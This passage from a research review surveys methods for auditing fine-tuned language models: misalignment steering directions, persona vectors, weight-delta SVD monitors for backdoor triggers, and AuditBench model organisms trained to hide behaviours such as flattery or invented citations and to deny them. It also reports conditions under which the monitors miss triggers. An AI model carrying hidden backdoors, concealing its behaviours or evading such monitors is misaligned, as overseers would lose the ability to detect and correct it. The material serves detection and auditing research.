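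Adding the direction increases misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir added theirs to three models that were already misaligned, and the number of misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20, from 7 to 10 out of 20 and from 30 to 48 out of 80. Nadaf's test is more informative because it used the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had never been fine-tuned to misbehave. Misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4 per cent as the strength of the addition increased, while at least 98 per cent of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. Nadaf had extracted the subspace from this model before training any misaligned version of it, so the model could already produce the behaviour when steered towards it.

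### Transfer between fine-tunes

If one direction explains emergent misalignment in general, a direction from one fine-tuned model should also work in others. The word "convergent" in Soligo and colleagues' title refers to this claim. They compared models trained on different narrow datasets and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between the models' directions in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 90 and 78 per cent of their misalignment. Nadaf points out that all these models were low-rank fine-tunes of one released model, so the result shows that different updates to a common starting point converge, but not that unrelated models would.

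Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions can differ even between fine-tunes of the same model. They extracted directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared them across layers. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier result. But the medical direction and one from insecure code averaged −0.04, about the same as two unrelated vectors. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent. Part of that rise could come from general disruption, because Li and colleagues compared it only with no removal and with removal of the model's own direction, not with removal of a random direction.

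The format of the training data seems to strongly affect both the misalignment direction and the amount of misalignment. The medical, financial and sports datasets behind the earlier result all consist of requests for advice answered with bad advice. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code-completion tasks with the same content. In Qwen, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice. Changing a dataset's format without changing its content also cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. The directions from the advice datasets may therefore be so similar partly because the datasets share a format.

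Their broader explanation is that emergent misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. They ran the base model on 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses the between-model subtraction and finds, consistent with this, that fine-tuning shifts activations on training and evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar ways.

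The training method can also change the direction of the shift. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. The LoRA model gave 3.4 per cent misaligned answers and the fully fine-tuned model 0.3 per cent. The cosine between the activation difference and the misalignment direction was 0.17 for LoRA at rank 1 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from misalignment. They also transplanted a misalignment direction from one model into another that shared only its pretraining. The direction had a weak effect there, producing 2.83 per cent misaligned answers, against about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

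"Misalignment" may also be too broad a label for one direction. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A direction computed from a single alignment score averages over these kinds. The behaviour also does not appear reliably in every setting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

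### Persona vectors

Researchers looked for the emergent-misalignment direction after observing a surprising behaviour, whereas persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a named character trait. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An automated pipeline uses the description to make the model show the trait in some answers and suppress it in others, for example by instructing it in the system prompt to be evil or kind. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two groups of answers.

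Researchers can project the activation difference from fine-tuning onto a trait's vector to see whether the model has moved towards that trait. Chen and colleagues reported that these vectors predict personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning, and they used projections to screen training data before use. This monitoring only covers traits that somebody has thought to name, so an auditor who checks for evil and sycophancy would not discover that a model had learned to recommend frozen butter.

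Persona vectors seem fairly stable under training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that vectors extracted early in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining still steer the finished chat model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard procedure fails to extract a trait from a model, a vector from a related fine-tune can work. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the steering method. Some misalignment remained even though the vector raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test above its original level, so loss of honesty may be only part of what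 the training did.

The vectors can also limit a shift during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise teach, so fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction.

If this explanation is right, steering away from the trait during training should make the trait stronger, because the optimiser has to compensate for the steering. Drake and Eberstadt observed this with bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to about 50 per cent, a result that held over three training runs. Steering with random vectors of the same size left the rate at or below the baseline.

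In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised the trait's expression from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. It also changed how the models handled harmful requests, usually improving it, though not when the trait was sycophancy and the model was Llama. This suggests that persona vectors overlap with whatever controls refusal. Each result comes from a single training run.

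A third option is to remove the directions throughout training. When Nadaf did this with the subspace from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5 per cent. The result is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play a bad character at all. Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the same principle. It did little against the traces of false facts, but Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

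Li and colleagues tested whether narrow fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona by comparing fine-tuned models with base models that had been told to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmful answers were concentrated on prompts similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer. In the models told to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, with large differences between models. A persona vector may therefore describe part of the change caused by fine-tuning without describing which prompts the change affects.

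### Whether a steering vector is unique

Calling a vector "the" misalignment direction assumes that no other vector would do equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption is false. For small changes, the effect of steering on the output scores is approximately

Δo ≈ α J v,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If some vector n satisfies J n = 0, then J(v + n) = J v, and v + n steers exactly as v does. Whenever J has such a null space, infinitely many vectors have the same effect. An experimenter who looks only at outputs cannot tell which of them the model uses.

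The mathematics is sound, although it holds exactly only within the linear approximation, and the null space also varies with the prompt. The experiments are less convincing. They added random orthogonal directions to steering vectors for five traits in two models, and the output changed negligibly. But random directions may have little effect on later layers anyway, which is why the tests of the Activation Difference Lens did not use them as a baseline.

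In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared difference-of-means vectors with the directions of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either kind of vector produced outputs with similar scores. This is suspicious at −0.54, since roughly opposite vectors should push the output in opposite directions. One explanation is that neither vector had much effect at the strength used.

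*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with vectors optimised for the same purpose. The two kinds were nearly orthogonal in all three models tested, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.04, but had comparable effects on behaviour. Difference-of-means vectors from two ways of constructing the contrast had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in the largest model, but only 0.26 and −0.01 in the others.

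Studies have also found more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they differ geometrically, although steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other work that found cones of directions that can control refusal.

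A difference of means may also be a poor summary of the examples behind it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works reliably when the individual differences point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are well separated. Researchers can check both conditions before steering. If either fails, the behaviour probably does not correspond to a single direction, even though the difference of means still gives one.

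### Sufficiency and normal use

If adding αv to a model's activations makes it give misaligned answers, then v is sufficient to make the later layers produce misalignment under those conditions. This doesn't show that anything in the model normally produces v. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding a way to control a behaviour, which steering does, and claiming that the model represents a concept, which implies an internal variable that its own computation uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

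The size of the intervention is one clue. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering vectors for two simple language tasks, changing present-tense verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They also gave the model a version of each prompt with correct examples, which led it to do the task without steering. They could then compare the steering vector with the change in activation that the examples produced.

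The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At full length, they achieved 54 per cent of the effect of copying in the natural activations at all remaining layers in Qwen, and 82 per cent in Llama. At natural length, they achieved about 1 and 2 per cent. Copying in the natural activation at only the steered layer also did almost nothing. In Qwen, a steering vector for a different task and the direction of the natural change each worked at least as well as the right vector when scaled to the same length. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, and they intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so the ratios may not apply to misalignment. The results do show that a vector can steer very effectively without resembling what the model normally does at that point.

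In one experiment in the same paper, an edit does change something the model uses. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves, then altered its internal record of the state halfway through. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other, against about 2 per cent after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit gave the model a state to calculate with and did not just push it towards a particular answer.

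There is no comparable rule for what a misaligned model should do next, so tests of whether it normally uses the direction have to be less direct. One test is to remove the direction, and the reductions in misalignment described above are evidence that the models depend on it. But removal also deletes whatever the base model already had along that direction. For instance, Nadaf's subspace overlapped considerably with a direction associated with being an assistant. Repeating the training-time experiment without that overlap still prevented all misalignment, so damage to the assistant direction does not explain the result.

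Another test is whether natural variation along the direction correlates with worse behaviour. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or appended random tokens to them, and measured how the fine-tuned models' answers changed. Across six tests, the correlation between position along the misalignment direction and harmfulness ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction they fitted to predict harmfulness from the base model's activations did better in every test, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. A direction that can induce or suppress misalignment is therefore evidently not always the best predictor of when it will occur.

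Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the model that contribute to the misalignment direction. They ranked attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, by how much each one's fine-tuned output pushed the base model towards that direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three of their fine-tunes. They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with the base model's outputs. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent for the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for the sports one. These drops were much larger than when they replaced random heads in the same layers. This is better evidence than steering of what the model normally uses, because it only restores the base model's values. However, the test used only nine questions, and the answers that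 defined the directions all came from the medical model, which may exaggerate how much the three models have in common.

The direction a fine-tuned model uses may differ from the one that training wrote into its weights. Soligo and colleagues also trained a misaligned model with a rank-one adapter, whose weight delta can write to only one direction. According to Nadaf, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output lowered misaligned answers only from 17 to 13 per cent. The activation differences further downstream were more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. The later layers apparently bring the adapter's output closer to the misalignment direction, so an analyst who looked only at the weight delta would see a different vector.

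## Singular directions of the weight change

A weight delta does not depend on a choice of contrasting prompts, but it has one number per model weight, often billions in total, so an analyst must condense it before interpreting it. Singular value decomposition does this by splitting each matrix's delta into directions and ranking them by strength. Researchers had reason to expect useful information in the delta, because earlier work had shown that adding or subtracting a whole delta can change a model's behaviour predictably.

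### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated all of a model's weights as one long vector θ. They called the change from fine-tuning a task vector,

τ = θ_ft − θ_base,

and made new models by adding a multiple of it to existing weights:

θ_new = θ + λτ.

Adding the weight change, scaled by λ, to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model when λ = 1, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. The value of λ was chosen by testing on held-out data.

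In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which increases as a model's predictions get worse, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. Training the model directly to predict toxic text badly also stopped the toxic outputs, but it destroyed the model, raising perplexity above 10 billion.

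Adding task vectors to a model combines skills. On eight image-classification tasks, models with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2 per cent. Task vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal, except when the tasks were related, such as recognising digits in different sets of images. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that this is why the vectors interfere so little when added. All the models in their experiments started from the same pretrained weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats near-orthogonality as critical, but warns that because networks are nonlinear, combined deltas can interact in ways that addition would not predict.

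Task arithmetic therefore gives control over a behaviour without anyone having to interpret the delta. But subtracting a whole task vector reverses everything that fine-tuning changed, which is little help to an auditor who doesn't know what the model learned and needs to break the delta into parts.

### Singular value decomposition and stable rank

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

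ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The u_i are the left singular vectors and the v_i are the right singular vectors. All have length one, and within each set they are at right angles to one another. If the matrix receives the vector m, fine-tuning adds

ΔW m = Σ_i σ_i (v_iᵀ m) u_i

to its output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* interprets the parts as follows. The right vector v_i is an input pattern, and v_iᵀ m measures how strongly the current input matches it. The left vector u_i is the direction that the matrix writes when the pattern is present, and the singular value σ_i is the gain. The signs are arbitrary, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves their product unchanged.

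After full fine-tuning, nearly all the singular values may be non-zero, though many may be tiny. Ordinary rank counts a tiny singular value the same as a large one, so researchers often use the stable rank instead:

stable rank = (Σ_i σ_i²) / σ₁².

A delta with singular values 3 and 1 has rank 2, but its stable rank is (9 + 1)/9 = 10/9, or about 1.11. The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the sum of squared singular values. Rank-one truncation keeps that component, 3u₁v₁ᵀ, and discards the other. No rank-one matrix is closer to the delta in total squared error.

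A direction can carry most of the change in this sense and still produce only a small part of the effect on some inputs. If the matrix receives m = 0.1v₁ + v₂, the full delta adds 0.3u₁ + u₂, and truncation removes u₂, the larger part. If ordinary text mostly matched v₁ and a rare trigger phrase matched v₂, the truncated model would keep the general effect of fine-tuning but lose its response to the trigger. The decomposition ranks directions only by the size of the weight change, not by how common the inputs are or how much the outputs matter.

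### Monitoring with singular directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used singular directions to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs. They built on an earlier finding that safety training changed activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight delta.

The method decomposes the weight changes of two matrices in each layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection. Both matrices write directly into the residual stream, so the left singular vectors of their changes lie in the same space as the activations. The method keeps the top 20 left singular vectors for each matrix, or 40 per layer. This number was chosen empirically, not from an estimate of how many behaviours a fine-tune adds.

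The monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. It first records the lowest and highest values on ordinary chats, then flags any input with a value outside that range. After each flag it widens the range to include the new value. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens and leave out the last three layers.

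Keeping more directions makes it more likely that one of them responds to the unwanted behaviour, but it causes more false alarms. If n − 1 ordinary chats have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary chat has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so the false-positive rate with t directions is at most 2t/n. With 1,280 directions from a 32-layer model and 50,000 chats, the bound is about 5 per cent. The measured rates in the main backdoor tests were below 1 per cent, perhaps because unusual chats tend to be extreme along many directions at once.

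Zhong and Raghunathan also give a simple reason to expect a backdoor to appear among the top directions. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single fixed input z. Each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by an error signal g_t multiplied by zᵀ, so after T steps at learning rate η,

ΔW = −η (Σ_t g_t) zᵀ,

which has rank one. Real training uses many inputs, and the input to a given matrix shifts as earlier layers learn. But a trigger phrase that recurs throughout the training data and always calls for the same response comes fairly close to this case.

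The base weights can also write along u_i, and the cosine similarity includes both their contribution and that of ΔW. The monitor does not check whether ΔW produced the activation in that direction. Calibration on ordinary chats compensates for this, since the monitor only has to detect whether the total is unusual.

### Detection of backdoors and unlearned topics

The main tests used models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. The published detection rates vary. Zhong and Raghunathan's online summary, *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, reports detecting 44 to 100 per cent of first uses of the trigger at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, with perfect detection in 9 of 13 models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites 56 to 100 per cent from Zhong and Raghunathan's paper. The newest version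 of that paper gives 93 to 100 per cent, although one of the nine setups in its main results has a rate of 67 per cent.

The appendix lists results for individual checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Their averages after full fine-tuning are much lower than the new main results:

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged in main results | Average of checkpoints in appendix |
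|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One phrase | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | One phrase | 100% | 98.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases, both required | 100% | 56.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases, either sufficient | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| LoRA | Three phrases, any sufficient | 66.7% | – |
| LoRA | Four other designs | 100% each | – |

The 56.4 per cent figure matches the bottom of the range that Khilar cites, so the older results are probably still in the appendix. The method was clearly weaker after full fine-tuning in those results, but not in the new ones. The false-positive rates also differ, which suggests that Zhong and Raghunathan reran the experiment with different settings, so it is unclear how much full fine-tuning harms detection.

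Detection can also be unstable across checkpoints. In one run with two required phrases, the share of flagged completions went from 92 to 42, 46, 100 and 100 per cent over five successive checkpoints. In the run with a single phrase, the share was already 100 per cent at step 100, although the backdoors only took hold around step 250. Some directions apparently respond to a trigger before it reliably affects behaviour.

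Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak LoRA result to the choice of phrases. Two of the three were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats and so widen the normal range. But this explains only part of the problem. When they trained a new model with rarer phrases, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 per cent.

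Two comparisons suggest that the subtraction and the decomposition both matter. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's, they caught every triggered completion in two of the five models with poisoned feedback. In another, they caught 7 per cent at a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, which is no better than chance. A monitor that flags any prompt with a large activation difference caught 12 to 97 per cent of triggered prompts in the same five models, but it also flagged 39 to 85 per cent of harmful prompts without a trigger. Separate directions can distinguish poisoning from safety training, but the length of the activation difference doesn't, because both enlarge it.

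The monitor also works on unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject. It flagged 91 per cent of completions on the forgotten subject in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95 per cent in one trained to withhold harmful content. In a third, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36 per cent. False-positive rates on ordinary chats were below 2 per cent. Directions from an unlearning delta probably respond to the forgotten subject because a model has to detect a subject to respond to it differently.

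The Harry Potter training changed more than whether the model recognises the subject. When asked about the giant spider Aragog, the model placed it in a story called "Harry Huggins". With the flagged directions projected out of its activations, it named the Harry Potter books but gave R.L. Stine as their author.

### Auditing released models

For an open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran one million chats through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten chats with the highest cosine similarity and the ten with the lowest. They had GPT-5.1 describe each set of 20 in at most ten words, then counted keywords in the descriptions.

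Llama had the most directions related to mathematics, with 64, compared with 23 for Qwen and 15 for OLMo. Qwen had 26 related to emoji, while the other two had one or two each. Only Qwen had directions for political content, mostly Chinese political essays. Refusal appeared in about 5 per cent of the descriptions for Qwen and Llama but under 2 per cent for OLMo. All three models had a few directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

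Some of these readings match the models' behaviour. On 50 requests where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan also checked the readings against it. They found Midjourney prompts in about 0.1 per cent of a sample. But political content made up 2 to 4 per cent and had no directions, and mathematics made up 5 to 8 per cent and had only 15. They argue that including a subject in the training data may not be enough to change behaviour, and point out that OLMo is poor at mathematics. They recommend testing readings against behaviour instead of training data.

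Keyword counts need a baseline. The word "multilingual" appears in 47 to 67 per cent of the descriptions, depending on the model. The chats at the extremes of almost any direction may just be unusual ones, such as those that switch languages, whether or not they relate to the fine-tuning. Comparing models on the same chats gives better evidence, so the emoji result is stronger than the Midjourney one. The clearest contrast comes from the model trained to forget Harry Potter. "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of its extreme chats, compared with one to four in each of five other models, although the audits did not all use the same number of chats.

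Extracting the directions requires no text, but interpreting them this way does. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the audit cannot reveal the backdoor if no chat contains the trigger. Later methods avoid this limitation by decoding the directions into tokens.

### Separating one fine-tune from fine-tuning in general

The top directions of a delta could also reflect changes that almost any fine-tuning of the same base model would make. Khilar found evidence of this with a different measure, which scores how strongly the delta of the early layers' input matrices acts on each vocabulary token. The scores for two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw measure picks up is unrelated to the particular training data.

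Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its average in a few clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was then part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time. The changes in those weights therefore identified the trigger but were not necessary for the behaviour. Some activation directions are similarly informative without being necessary.

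Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, also use known fine-tunes as a reference, but treat the whole delta as a vector, as task arithmetic does. They train some models to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some to be ordinarily helpful. They average the deltas in each group and combine the last two averages into a single non-harmful one. They then approximate an unknown delta as

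ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

where μ_C is the average harmful delta, μ_N is the non-harmful one, and neither coefficient can be negative. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it had a rank correlation of at least 0.986 with the share of harmful examples in the training data. Models trained to refuse the same harmful prompts scored much lower, so the score reflects the response that training rewarded and not just the subject of the prompts.

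Bao and colleagues compared this method with an adapted version of the singular directions from *Watch the Weights*. They measured how well each separated harmful fine-tunes from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.91 to 1.00 across four settings, and the singular directions scored 0.57 to 0.66. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the singular directions, because Zhong and Raghunathan designed them to flag inputs, not to classify whole models, and because Bao and colleagues' LoRA fine-tunes changed only the query and value matrices, which do not write directly into the residual stream.

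Even so, the gap shows that the references supply a label, much as the choice of contrasting texts does for a difference-of-means direction. They also restrict the search to objectives the auditor has thought to train, whereas singular directions come from the suspect model's delta and can in principle reveal something unexpected.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 model organisms for comparing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. There are four organisms for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

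Half the organisms learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model showed that behaviour. The other half learned from chat transcripts, 3,000 that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues then used an automated system to pressure the organisms into confessing, and rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing. They trained some organisms to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the others with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions.

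Each stage has its own LoRA adapter of rank 64. The first stayed frozen while they trained the second, and they then added the two:

ΔW = ΔW_behaviour + ΔW_denial.

The tools were compared by how often an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could identify an organism's behaviour within ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the organism's internals. It has another language model write the openings of many texts, which the organism continues outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or change activations helped a little on some document-trained organisms but hardly at all on the transcript-trained ones. None of the tools compared the organism with its base model.

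### Truncating the delta to rank one

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces rank truncation, which replaces each weight delta with its first singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds the results to the base model. The researchers then question the new model. They developed the method after noticing that most of the matrices in an AuditBench adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest component encoded the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones encoded the effect of training the model not to confess it. If so, the truncated model would have the behaviour and disclose it when questioned.

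Each truncated organism answered 15 questions designed to draw out a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. The whole experiment was repeated nine times.

One model organism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When asked what quirk it might prefer not to mention, the full model answered that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated model answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested posing as an AI researcher to test this.

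The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for document-trained organisms and 18 to 38 per cent for transcript-trained ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the questions. Even before the training against confession, the document-trained organisms confessed 59 per cent of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5 per cent. The documents describe the behaviour in words, while the transcripts only demonstrate it, so a transcript-trained model may be less able to describe its behaviour even if truncation undoes the training against confession. Results were also worse for behaviours that appear only in special situations, such as writing a flawed reward function, than for overt ones, such as deferring to users.

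The high score is less exceptional than it appears, because the text-completion tool in AuditBench reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on document-trained organisms without access to the base model, depending on how the organisms were trained not to confess. The scores are hard to compare exactly because the investigators were different language models, and the organisms may also have been built from different models. AuditBench's main results are for versions of Llama 3.3 70B, while the published example of an adapter's singular values is from a version of Qwen 3 14B.

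The same paper's second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the differences between the output scores of a fine-tuned model and a reference model. It performed as well as rank truncation without decomposing any weights. The hidden information in these organisms could therefore be accessed in several ways, so success with one component doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the behaviour there.

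### Does the first component hold the behaviour?

According to the paper's abstract, the results show that behavioural changes from fine-tuning are "geometrically concentrated". The researchers have elsewhere called the more specific hypothesis about the first component speculative and unverified. They also note that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put two behaviours into separate singular components.

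The mathematics gives a reason for doubt. Singular vectors are always at right angles, whether or not the behaviours are. Suppose two behaviours respond to perpendicular input patterns p and q, and write in directions a and b with equal strength:

ΔW = a pᵀ + b qᵀ.

Let a and b have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The squared singular values are then 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the stable rank is 2/1.6 = 1.25. This looks like one dominant behaviour and one minor one. But the first left vector points exactly halfway between a and b, and truncation leaves

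½ (a + b)(p + q)ᵀ.

Either input pattern now produces an equal mixture of both behaviours. The first component can therefore combine two behaviours even when the stable rank is near 1. Zhong and Raghunathan similarly acknowledge that their method cannot handle superposition and assumes that singular value decomposition gives the right basis.

If one behaviour has changed the weights much more than the other, the first component will mostly reflect that behaviour. This could easily have happened in AuditBench. At a batch size of eight, 40,000 documents take 5,000 training steps and 6,000 transcripts take 750, at the same learning rate. The behaviour adapter may dominate the sum in document-trained organisms because it had more training. That would also explain why their stable ranks are more concentrated at low values than those of the transcript-trained organisms. If so, truncation succeeds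 because of a particular training recipe, and longer training against confession could make the first component reflect the denial instead.

Results from other models also count against a general rule. The researchers tried truncation on a model from an earlier auditing study, which had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for a certain style of variable name in Python code. The investigator had only ten guesses. It identified none of the biases at rank one, and three at ranks two and three. At rank three it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. This model's deltas had much higher stable ranks, as one would expect if the biases were spread over more components.

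A single behaviour can also depend on several components. *ProjLens* (2026) examines backdoors in the projector of a multimodal model, the part that passes image information to the language model. A backdoor never worked when the weight delta was truncated to rank one, but it worked 75.4 per cent of the time at rank three. In *Watch the Weights*, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with a trigger from those without was the twelfth in its matrix. An analyst who kept only the first component would have discarded that direction, though detecting a trigger is different from producing the behaviour.

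AuditBench allows a more direct test, because each delta is the sum of two adapters that Sheshadri and colleagues trained separately. Anyone with both adapters could measure how closely the first component of the sum matches each one, and compare the truncated model with a model that has only the behaviour adapter. A second test would remove the first component and keep the rest. If the hypothesis is right, that model should lose the behaviour. Researchers would need to measure the behaviour directly, because confessions alone cannot show whether it is still there. Scaling down the whole delta would be a useful control, since truncation also shrinks the delta, and a smaller delta might by itself weaken the training against confession.

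Even a positive result might apply only to low-rank training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) decomposes the complete weight matrices before and after training and finds that LoRA introduces strong new singular directions, while full fine-tuning mostly makes smaller changes to existing ones. In one model, the difference disappeared at LoRA rank 2,048, but each AuditBench adapter has rank 64. All 56 organisms use LoRA, so their concentrated deltas may partly reflect the training method rather than the behaviours they learned.

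## Models trained to describe a difference in words

Rank truncation relies on a fine-tuned model to describe its own behaviour when questioned, which it was not trained to do. Other methods train a language model to describe differences or activations in words, in the hope that it will also describe changes nobody has labelled. The auditor then gets a sentence instead of a vector or a word list. Some of these models work from the weight delta and others from the activation difference.

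### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the WeightDiffQA task. Given a base model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how they differ, a method must answer in plain language. As with model organisms, researchers can pick the answer first, such as "Harry Potter", and then fine-tune a model so that the answer is correct. They can therefore produce as many labelled examples as their budget allows.

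Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter A that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. Each training example consists of a fine-tuned model M_i, a question q_i and the correct answer y_i. The same adapter is attached to every M_i, and training adjusts only the adapter, to make the correct answers more probable:

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P(y_{i,t} | q_i, y_{i,<t}; M_i + A),

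where y_{i,t} is the t-th token of answer i. The task allows any question, but each adapter in the experiments learned only one, such as "What topic were you trained on?"

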